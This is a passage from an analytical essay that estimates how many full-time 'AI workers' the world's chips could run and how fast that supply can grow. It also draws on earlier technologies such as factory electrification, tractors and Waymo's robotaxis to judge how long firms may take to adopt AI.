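- 33 million × 4.2 ≈ 139 million full-time AI workers
- 171 million × 4.2 ≈ 718 million full-time AI workers

The 7 million figure for OpenAI needs a different conversion, because Epoch had already divided a full day's tokens by what a person does in eight hours. Applying the factor of 4.2 would therefore count the nights twice. The only adjustment left is for weekends, when chips also run, and multiplying by seven fifths gives about 10 million full-time workers.

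caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, makes the opposite mistake. The essay estimates from the price of tokens that half an hour on an H100 buys an hour of expert work, so the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could do 8 million hours of work every hour. It sets this against a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add about 1% to their number. But those people do not work every hour of the week. The chips do, so they are worth 34 million full-time workers, or about 3%.

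The essay gives no source for its figure of a billion knowledge workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) treats 6.8 million digital employees as 0.7% of a total, which implies 970 million people, so the figure is at least in common use. As a rough check, dividing the $20 trillion or so that knowledge workers earn by a billion gives $20,000 each, which is believable as a world average, though both numbers are imprecise. Epoch's range comes to between 14% and 72% of the world's knowledge workers if there are a billion of them. If there are only 700 million, it comes to between 20% and 103%, so the number of workers is still much less uncertain than the number of agents.

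The factor of 4.2 also assumes that agents work at human speed, but their speed depends on the task. 01.me estimates that its 6.8 million digital employees could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. Agents that have to click through ordinary desktop programs are no faster than people and need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. A count of copies can therefore greatly understate the labour they do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power, with each copy thinking 50 times as fast as a person. If output rose in proportion to thinking speed, those copies would equal 210 million full-time workers.

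Epoch's range assumes that all the memory is available for agents, but training, research and ordinary chat will take a share. If agents got 44% of the capacity, the fraction that OpenAI devoted to all its users in 2025, the range would fall to between 61 and 316 million workers. The count also applies only to tasks that AI can do, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that these include few complete freelance projects so far.

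### How much the assumptions matter

Epoch's article on the compute crunch makes it possible to vary the assumptions while holding the chips constant. It covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and supposes that all of them run Kimi K2.6. That model scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch's index of capabilities, so GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work can stand in for what Kimi would need. Multiplying by 4.2 then gives the number of full-time workers:

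| Tokens read for each 1,000 written | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | AI workers, if an hour of work takes 100,000 tokens | AI workers, if an hour of work takes 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 3 billion | 300 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 910 million | 91 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 76 million | 7.6 million |

For the same chips and model, the largest number is 400 times the smallest. The top row is too high for most office work, since the average request from a coding agent contains about 25,000 tokens and long sessions run to several hundred thousand. The bottom row is too low, because Epoch's calculation assumes the model reprocesses all 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. An agent that keeps its history in the cache avoids most of that computation, although the history still takes up memory.

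The number of tokens a task takes is hard to estimate, even for one model. In *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, Lee cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold. Energy use also depends on how an agent works. In an experiment at KAIST, a South Korean university, an agent that repeatedly revised its answers used 136.5 times as much energy as a single chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at once used less than half as much energy as repeated revision and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. A more efficient method can therefore let existing chips run more AI workers.

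Using a smaller model also increases the number of AI workers that the same chips can run. If GPT-5 uses 50 billion weights per token rather than 300 billion, the same amount of computation produces six times as many tokens. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion, and its developer charges $4 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Assuming smaller models raises Epoch's count for 2027 from 171 million agents to billions. Comparing those billions with the world's billion knowledge workers would be misleading, because the smaller models can do less of each job.

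### One company's chips or the world's

An older method starts from the computing used to train a model. It can be used without knowing who owns which chips, because a company able to train the model must have enough hardware to do so and can use that hardware afterwards to run copies. Tom Davidson, who wrote the growth report for Open Philanthropy, applied this method to GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. At 10¹² operations per token, the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. He assumed each copy would generate ten tokens a second, so the chips could run 300,000 copies.

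This method works even for models that don't exist yet, as long as someone can guess the size of the training run. But it gives a minimum, because a company that devotes only a tenth of its chips to training could run ten times as many copies by using all of them for inference.

The larger objection is that a developer can rent more chips than it already uses. If a model can do work worth $50 an hour on hardware that costs a few dollars an hour, its developer can outbid almost anyone else for it. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of the computing power they use. Epoch estimates that they and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so access to all of it would multiply their combined capacity by between three and five.

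A single developer might not be able to rent all the world's chips. Google and Meta would rather run their own models than help a competitor, and a government that regarded the model as a military asset might forbid running it on foreign chips. The developer would also have to outbid customers who already use their chips profitably. But if several companies have similar models, as they do now, the total number of AI workers hardly depends on which company gets the chips. A count based on the chips used for a training run is most useful for the first weeks after one company pulls ahead, when it has only the hardware it already controls. The deployment gap is likely to last long enough for rental contracts to expire and for chips to go to whoever will pay most, so an estimate of the gap should start from the world's chips.

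## Projecting how fast the supply of AI workers can grow

The chips shipped through 2027 may be too few to do half of the world's computer work, but manufacturers add more every quarter. If the number of AI workers keeps growing severalfold each year, even a severe shortage will end within two or three years, and hardware will add little to the deployment gap. Growth could be much slower if each task comes to need more computing, if memory runs short, or if nobody will pay for chips before there are customers.

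### How long a shortage would last

If the number of AI workers grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of F is

t = ln F / ln g

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute, the peak arithmetic speed of all AI chips, grew 2.6 times. A tenfold rise takes 1.5 years at the faster rate and 2.4 years at the slower one.

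The supply of AI workers may need to grow less than tenfold. If there are a billion knowledge workers, doing half of their work would take 500 million full-time AI workers. The chips shipped through 2027 could run 61 to 316 million if agents get 44% of the capacity. To reach 500 million, the supply would have to grow by a factor of 1.6 to 8.2, which would take four months to 1.4 years at the faster growth rate and six months to 2.2 years at the slower one.

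These times are measured from the end of 2027. If the capability doesn't arrive until 2031, the shortage may already be over, so hardware matters most to forecasters who expect the capability soon.

### Why the two rates differ

Memory and the links between chips limit how many agents can run, as does raw compute. Nvidia's Blackwell generation improved memory and links more than arithmetic speed. By mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak arithmetic speed but about 73% of its capacity to run agents. The capacity to run agents per unit of raw compute therefore rose about 1.8-fold over the year.

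That jump will be hard to repeat. On Epoch's index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, but Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. If yearly additions keep growing 3.3-fold a year, total capacity will grow about 3.6-fold in the next year and 3.4-fold in the year after.

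The 4.6-fold growth estimate is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 reflects only uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies have bought, not errors in the index, such as the twofold overestimate that Epoch found for the GB300. The GB300 and the closely related B300 account for about 47% of the total. If the index overstates only these two chips, both by a factor of two, and hardly any were in use a year earlier, capacity grew about 3.5 times.

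Longer records also point to a lower rate. Epoch AI found that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In its May 2026 article on the compute crunch, Epoch AI projected that the capacity to run a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year. Sales are growing more slowly, and total capacity cannot outgrow sales for long. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

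Growth of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year is therefore a better guide than 4.6 times. At that rate, the supply of AI workers would take 1.8 to 2.5 years to grow tenfold, so the shortage would still be brief.

### If each task needs more computing

All these rates assume that the hardware keeps running the same model on the same kind of request. The number of AI workers also depends on how much capacity each task takes up:

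growth in AI workers = growth in capacity / growth in capacity needed per task

Suppose the number of tokens per task triples every year while each token takes as much capacity as before. The tripling is an unmeasured assumption, chosen to test the claim.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Time for a tenfold rise in AI workers if needs per task stay the same | Time if needs per task triple every year |
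|---|---|---|
| 4.6 times | 1.5 years | 5.4 years |
| 3.4 times | 1.9 years | 18 years |
| 2.6 times | 2.4 years | never (the number falls 13% a year) |

Total token use has grown by more than this. Epoch's article on the compute crunch puts the growth at around tenfold a year, both for Google and for all providers together. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports growth of more than 25 times in the past year. But these totals rise when more people use AI, even if each task takes no more tokens than before.

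When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it cut the price of storing text in the cache by 75%, but the average cost of a task on one set of benchmarks rose from $3.14 to $3.69. Tom's Hardware attributes the increase to more expensive answers and reasoning.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the whole market, combining about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models with their benchmark scores. For models of equal quality, the price of a token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length before answering used enough extra tokens to at least cancel the savings. If token prices were halving over the same period, tokens per task must have at least doubled each year. With doubling, the tenfold rise takes 2.8 years when capacity grows 4.6 times a year, and almost nine years when it grows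 2.6 times. The estimate of the yearly price change is fragile, because it moved by 0.49 log points when Zhu left out benchmarks that models may have seen in training.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question. These costs include all the tokens a model uses on each question, so longer reasoning cannot explain why Zhu found so much less improvement.

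Much of the difference comes from what each study measures. Epoch tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score at any time. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model, so they save less. Zhu tracks prices across the market, where many customers move to newer models that think for longer. An old task can become far cheaper while the average task costs as much as ever, because people spend the savings on harder tasks.

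Epoch's approach suits the deployment gap better because what matters after the capability date is how much computing the same work takes. It may take a lot at first, but Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by a factor of 75 a year, and still fall by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. An AI accountant that needs too many chips on the capability date could need far fewer a year or two later.

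The price of a task can fall even if the task uses just as much computing. Sellers may accept lower profits, and one reader of the article asked how much of the fall came from investors covering the companies' losses. Cheaper chips also explain part of the fall. The benchmarks consist of exam questions, chess and puzzles, and developers may train their models to do well on these tests. Another reader argued that the cost of finished work would fall by less than a factor of 13 a year, because it includes failed attempts and paying someone to check the result.

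Still, the shortage would be short even if only a small part of the 13-fold fall is real. If the computing a given task needs only halves each year, and raw compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the number of AI workers grows 5.2-fold a year and rises tenfold in 1.4 years. A long shortage would require the same work to keep taking more computing after AI can do it. The evidence for that is weak, though it is much stronger for work at the edge of what AI can do.

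### Memory, chip plants, buildings and power

Growth can continue only if suppliers expand chips, memory, buildings and electricity together, because a chip needs the other three to run. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, names logic chips (the processors themselves), memory and power as the main bottlenecks in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

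Memory looks like the tightest limit for the next few years. A new memory plant usually takes two years or more to build and equip, so plans made now have little effect before 2028 or 2029. MegaObzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*, a Russian news item that relies partly on the Business Times, expects the supply of memory wafers, the silicon discs from which makers cut memory chips, to grow by only about 12% a year in 2027 and 2028. About half would go into high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three main makers, would together ship 47% more of it in 2027 than in 2026. (The item gives the amounts in gigabytes, which would be enough for some hundred million GB300 chips a year and is probably a mistake for gigabits. The percentage is the same either way.)

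With a 47% rise in shipments, the amount in use could grow by a factor of only about 2.5 during 2027, even if the two companies had shipped nothing before 2026. If shipments then grew 12% in 2028, in line with the wafers, the amount in use could grow by a factor of at most 1.7 that year. The number of agents that chips can hold at once can grow no faster than this unless each agent needs less memory.

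If supply grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, the high estimate of 316 million AI workers would still reach 500 million within a year. The low estimate of 61 million would need about four years, and probably more because growth would keep slowing. This slowdown is a better reason to expect a long shortage than the growth of tokens per task, although the figures come from a second-hand source. Memory makers can also fit more data on each wafer, and model developers can use less memory. Kimi K2.6, for example, compresses its cache, which takes more arithmetic but much less memory.

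Advanced processors come from a few very expensive plants, mostly owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The plants take several years to build and need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Dylan Patel expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030. For now, output can still rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power. But one buyer can grow that fast by taking a larger share of the plants' output, so this increase is weak evidence of how fast the plants can expand.

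China seems unlikely to make up a shortfall soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Data centres often take one to two years to build, less than chip plants. Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI (2026) expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. Companies pay for such sites well before they open. Dwarkesh Patel noted in the interview that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were forecast to spend $600 billion that year, enough to rent close to 50 gigawatts of computing for a year. The companies were adding far less than that, so much of the money was presumably for later years. Some of the growth over the next two years is therefore already under way, whatever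 happens to demand.

Connecting a data center to the electricity grid can take longer than constructing it, and can take several years in crowded areas. Companies can avoid part of the wait by installing gas turbines on site or choosing places with spare power, and they will pay a lot to do so because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. Dylan Patel doesn't expect power to be a problem in the United States. If he is right, the availability of power will affect where companies put their chips more than how many they can run.

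Because of these lead times, even very high prices cannot increase supply right away. If AI became able to do most office work in January 2028, nearly all the chips available in 2029 would come from plants that chipmakers had already decided to build.

### Paying for chips before the customers arrive

Computing power grows partly because chips improve and partly because buyers spend more on them. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49% more AI chip performance each year, according to Epoch AI. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so spending on chips must have grown roughly 1.7-fold a year.

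Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long unless AI starts to pay for itself. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. If it grew 1.7 times a year, it would reach about $5 trillion in three years and $14 trillion in five, which is more than a tenth of current world output. Epoch AI also calculated that data centres and their equipment already took 1.4% of US output in early 2026, twice their earlier share. If spending levelled off and only the chips improved, growth in computing power would eventually slow to about 1.5 times a year, and a tenfold rise would take almost six years.

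AI that did half of all computer work could easily earn trillions of dollars, but a developer has to order the computing before it knows when the money will come. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave the example of a laboratory that orders $1 trillion of computing a year and goes bankrupt because it misjudges demand by a year. At the tenfold yearly growth Anthropic has had, a company that owed $1 trillion for computing and expected to earn that much in revenue would collect only $100 billion if the growth came a year late.

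The risk can make a company order too little computing even when a large order would be just as profitable on average. Suppose that each dollar of computing supports two dollars of sales, in line with Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models. Suppose also that customers next year will want either $100 billion or $1 trillion of AI, with equal probability. A company that orders $50 billion of computing makes a $50 billion profit in either case. If it orders $500 billion, it makes $500 billion when demand is high and loses $400 billion when demand is low, which also averages $50 billion. A company that could not survive the loss will place the small order, and if demand turns out to be high, its customers will want ten times what it can supply.

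Doubt about how fast firms will adopt AI can therefore keep hardware scarce after they start adopting it. Some chip orders would wait for proof of adoption, and their lead times would start only then, so the hardware delay would partly add to the adoption delay.

Investors can share the risk, and so can cloud companies, which own many of the chips and have other income. Dwarkesh Patel mentioned that OpenAI had just raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion, while a gigawatt of computing cost $10–13 billion a year to rent. He guessed that the two companies would together add about four gigawatts that year, which would cost at most $52 billion. Investors can cover a bad year at that scale, but to cover a trillion-dollar bill they would have to put up about seven times the $140 billion raised in those two rounds.

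Anthropic's own spending fits Amodei's account. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, much more slowly than the company's revenue. Caution would explain the difference, but so would a shortage of chips.

### Who gets scarce capacity

There are already signs of a shortage. Demand for tokens seems to be growing about three times as fast as the capacity to produce them, though Epoch AI warns that its measures of demand are rough. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas during busy hours. Dylan Patel argues that an H100 is worth more today than three years ago, even though computer equipment normally loses value quickly and Nvidia has since released much better chips.

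In a shortage, providers can raise prices until some customers leave. Epoch AI expects programmers and others with very profitable uses to keep the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. Many of those users may lose little, since Tom's Hardware estimates that mid-priced models are 90% as capable as the best ones at a sixth of the price. But a model that is 90% as good on benchmarks may still be unable to take over a whole job.

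Scarce computing will not always go to the most valuable tasks, because what a customer can afford to pay for it depends on the task's value per token, and complex tasks can use many tokens. Suppose that AI can do an intermediate task worth $60 with 1 million tokens, and a complex task worth $600 with 30 million. At $10 per million tokens, the tasks cost $10 and $300, and both are worth giving to AI. If scarcity raises the price to $30, the intermediate task costs $30 and is still worth giving to AI, but the complex one costs $900. Customers then stop using AI for the complex task, although it is worth ten times as much, and the chips go to intermediate work.

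If the complex task needed only 5 million tokens, it would be the last to be dropped. But long tasks tend to use a lot of compute. In Epoch's calculation for Kimi K2.6, the longest requests cut the chips' output 40-fold, partly because the arithmetic grows faster than the length of the text. Caching saves much of that arithmetic but uses scarce memory.

A computing shortage could therefore delay the automation of some kinds of work far more than others. AI might take over half of all computer tasks while people kept the long projects, because the computing for those projects would cost more than the workers' salaries. Employers would keep hiring people for them until computing became cheaper, even if AI could do the work just as well.

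## Using earlier technologies to estimate adoption time

Once computing is cheap enough, employers may still take years to hand work over to AI. Forecasters usually estimate this delay from the spread of earlier technologies, but adoption times varied widely. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* collects figures showing that hybrid corn went from 10% to 90% of its final use in as little as four years, while steam locomotives took 54. Some of the longest delays began when the new technology was still worse or more expensive than what it replaced. Those early years come before the capability date, so they shouldn't count towards the deployment gap.

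### The logistic curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-adopters remain. The logistic curve describes this S-shape:

Y(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here Y(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t, M is the ceiling (the share who will ever adopt it), k is the speed of adoption, and m is the midpoint (the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling). *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) traces the method to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest.

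Adoption takes 4.4/k years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, where k is the speed of adoption. At a speed of 0.22, that is 20 years, and the number of adopters grows by about 25% a year at the start.

The ceiling on a technology's adoption can matter more than the speed. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from under 4% in 1971 to 11% in 1980 and about 20% in 1990, then levelled off. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the plateau to cheaper oil and the cost of storing waste. If firms never give AI more than 60% of computer work, then at a speed of 0.22 AI reaches half of all computer work about seven years after the midpoint of its adoption, when it does 30%, and if the ceiling is below 50%, it never reaches half.

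Early adoption figures provide very little information about the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops rising. Doubling a curve's ceiling and moving its midpoint three years later barely changes the part where adoption is low. Fast growth from a small base is therefore consistent with AI eventually doing most office work or only a small part of it.

A logistic curve also shows only the number of adopters, and a firm becomes an adopter the first time it uses AI for anything. Fink and colleagues cite research showing that the amount of use doesn't typically follow a logistic curve. Because the deployment gap depends on the share of work AI does, a curve fitted to the number of firms using AI would underestimate the gap.

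### Two explanations for the S-shape

One explanation for the logistic curve is that people learn about a technology from those who already use it, much as a disease spreads. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slows again near the end because few non-users are left. New adoption each year is then proportional to the number of users times the number of non-users, which produces a logistic curve.

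The other explanation is that the technology becomes worth buying at different times for different users. A machine that costs $1,000 a year and saves $10 an acre saves money only on farms larger than 100 acres. If the price falls to $500, it saves money on farms larger than 50 acres. When most farms are mid-sized and the price falls steadily, a few large farms buy the machine first, then the many mid-sized ones, then the last small ones. Adoption then also follows an S-shaped curve, even though every farmer knew about the machine from the start and bought it as soon as it was worthwhile.

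The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If firms mainly learn from each other, most of the delay will come after AI can do the work. If they mainly wait until a technology is profitable, much of the historical delay came before the technology could do the work, and forecasters who measure from its invention will overestimate the gap between capability and deployment.

### Factory electrification

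New York and London had electric generating stations by 1881. David (1990) found that electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories around 1900, and took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. If the ceiling was 100%, this implies a speed of about 0.15, or about 30 years to go from 10% to 90%.

Much of the benefit of electrification came later still, because it depended on changing the factory's layout. A steam-powered factory ran a whole production line from one huge engine. History News Network describes buildings with many floors stacked around the engine, and drive belts that all ran at the same speed. At first, owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the rest. Factories started to give each machine its own motor only in the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!).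 *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same workers and equipment.

According to David, factory owners waited because replacing a factory that still worked wasn't profitable. Suppose a factory lasts 40 years and its owner switches to separate motors only when it needs rebuilding anyway. If factories are evenly spread in age, one in forty switches each year. Half have switched after 20 years, even if every owner understands the advantages of separate motors and is willing to adopt them.

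Firms adopting AI can keep their buildings, but they have procedures that suit human workers, such as weekly meetings, forms and several rounds of approval. Changing them is cheaper than rebuilding a factory, but procedures never wear out, so a firm has no obvious moment when it must replace them.

The 40 years from 1881 to about 1920 probably overstate how long factories took to adopt electricity once the technology worked, because practical alternating-current motors appeared only towards the end of the 1880s and early electricity was expensive. The two decades in which adoption rose from 5% to 50% are a better guide.

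### Tractors

American farmers seem to have been even slower to buy tractors. They kept more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Tractor prices had fallen sharply by 1920 and were no lower in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers bought tractors much faster. Many historians therefore concluded that farmers in the 1920s had been too slow to switch.

Manuelli and Seshadri tested this with a model of farmers who have no reason to delay. These farmers can rent any machine, know everything about it, and choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses and labour each year. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated tractor quality from the prices and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955, and found that it more than doubled while the average price hardly changed.

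Wages were the other reason farmers waited to buy tractors. Farming with horses takes more labour, so tractors save more money when wages are high. Farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

With these changes included, the model closely matches the actual spread of tractors. If wages stay at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. If quality stays at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade. Much of the apparent reluctance to adopt tractors was therefore due to low wages and tractors that were not yet good enough.

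The result is less conclusive than it sounds. The researchers chose the model's settings to match the number of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so only its predictions for the years in between are a test. They also averaged prices over five years, which partly stands in for the cost of switching. And they did not try to explain why tractors improved so gradually. If manufacturers learned what to fix from the farmers who bought their machines, slow sales would have caused some of the slow improvement.

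Tractors also improved by becoming able to do more kinds of work. Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, shows that early tractors could do only a few farm tasks. They spread quickly for those uses, and reached other farms when manufacturers made them more general. AI's early success in programming resembles this. Patel argues that AI is used little elsewhere because the models lack an ability, which is essentially the explanation Manuelli and Seshadri give for tractors.

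AI may instead lower wages for some kinds of office workers. Employers would then save less by replacing those who remain, just as low wages in the 1930s gave farmers a reason to keep their horses.

### Self-driving taxis

Waymo, which dates from 2009, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. Six years later, it runs about 4,000 vehicles and provides more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to the research firm Sacra. UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* gives 15 metropolitan areas. The fleet is still concentrated in a few of them. Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 in Dallas and dozens in Denver.

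Uber completed 13.5 billion trips in 2025, including deliveries, according to TechDaily's *Waymo's Robotaxi Rides Take Off*. That is about 260 million a week, or roughly 500 for every Waymo trip.

Growth has been fast but uneven. Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in early 2026, and its co-chief executive told Bloomberg in February that it would pass a million by the end of the year (Claims Journal, 2026). In early December, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) still gave a figure of more than 500,000. That figure may be out of date, because *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state records showing about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were as busy as those in San Francisco and Los Angeles, the national total would be between 600,000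 and 700,000.

Mapping each city, getting permission to operate and acquiring cars have all held Waymo back since 2020. Claims Journal reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping to paid rides within months, but takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that the fleet had more than 3,000 cars in December 2025, so it grew by about a third in the following eleven months.

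Evidence that driverless cars are safe accumulates only as they drive. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020. The figures are Waymo's own, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

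Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so their rate takes far longer to measure. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars do better. At Waymo's present rate of 50 million miles a quarter, that would take 18 months. A fleet a hundredth of the size would need 150 years, so regulators could not have obtained proof about deaths early on, however well the cars drove.

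Law and evidence don't explain the whole delay. Waymo's cars drive almost half their miles in California without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride. The cars also had to become reliable in unusual situations, and federal investigators are looking into their behaviour around school buses. In some places, driverless taxis may still cost more than human drivers. If so, their capability date has not fully arrived, and not all of these six years count as deployment gap.

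### Average lags across many technologies

Economists have tried to avoid cherry-picking case studies by measuring many technologies at once. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 47 years after their invention. The version published in 2010 puts the average at 45 years. Both figures measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. They exclude the time between its arrival and its general use, although people often quote them as the time a technology takes to spread.

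The method estimates when a country adopted a technology from the shape of its growth curve. Use of a technology grows fastest just after it arrives, so if growth is slowing sharply in one country and has already levelled off in another, the second country probably started earlier. For steam and motor ships, which the researchers date from 1788, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The researchers kept about two thirds of their estimates and discarded the rest as implausible or imprecise.

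Late arrival in poorer countries greatly raises the average lag. The median lag in the 2008 version is 35 years, but American lags are much shorter, at about 20 years for electricity, 8 for personal computers and 5 for the internet.

Newer technologies also arrive sooner after they are invented. In Comin and Hobijn's data, the lag between invention and arrival is 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for inventions before 1950 to 15 for those after 2000. Even 15 may be too high, since the only two inventions in their data from after 2000 are the third and fourth generations of mobile network, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. But those two are upgrades to existing networks, and the data measure how many people live within range of a signal, whether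 or not they use it.

Some recent technologies were adopted slowly. By this measure, solar power took 56 years and electric cars took 37. Fink and colleagues count from the first silicon solar cell in 1954 and a prototype electric car in 1973, when neither technology could compete on price. Like the early tractors, both spent most of the lag becoming good and cheap enough for wide adoption.

These averages are a poor estimate of the deployment gap for AI because they include years of improvement before the capability date and end when a technology arrives. A chatbot arrives almost immediately, since people can use it by opening a website.

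### The case that AI will take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the transformative effects of AI are decades away. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies. They divide the path from research to economic effect into stages and claim that each stage has its own speed limit, so their argument doesn't depend on AI research slowing down.

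Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list four stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products from it, which takes time because a model that can do something is often not reliable enough to sell. An AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Individual users then have to learn what the product is good for. Finally, organisations, laws and customs adapt, as factories did to electric motors.

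Slow adoption also slows invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Developers can improve a product only as fast as people use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

AI adoption is slowest in safety-critical work because mistakes can cause serious harm and rare situations matter. In one of the pair's examples, summarised by Prospect, hospitals tried AI systems to predict conditions such as sepsis, but the systems often failed in real use. Narayanan's slides also cite radiology, where the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill. But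 radiologists also do more than read scans, so the example may reflect gaps in AI's abilities as much as slow adoption.

In September 2025 the pair restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They stressed that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so even an AI that redesigned itself could not remove them. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. They conceded that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

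The guide also separates access from use, since hundreds of millions of people may get a new capability within days of its release without using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. This is the guide's most striking figure, but it became weaker evidence of slow adoption when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Users changed their habits because one update improved the product, and they didn't need years to do it.

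The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the economy in *why i think ai take off is relatively slow*. As efficient sectors become cheaper, inefficient ones tend to take up a growing share of spending. Governments run or subsidise many of these inefficient sectors, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI slowly and use it badly. Regulators can also hold back sectors that adopt AI faster. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the Food and Drug Administration still has to approve each drug.

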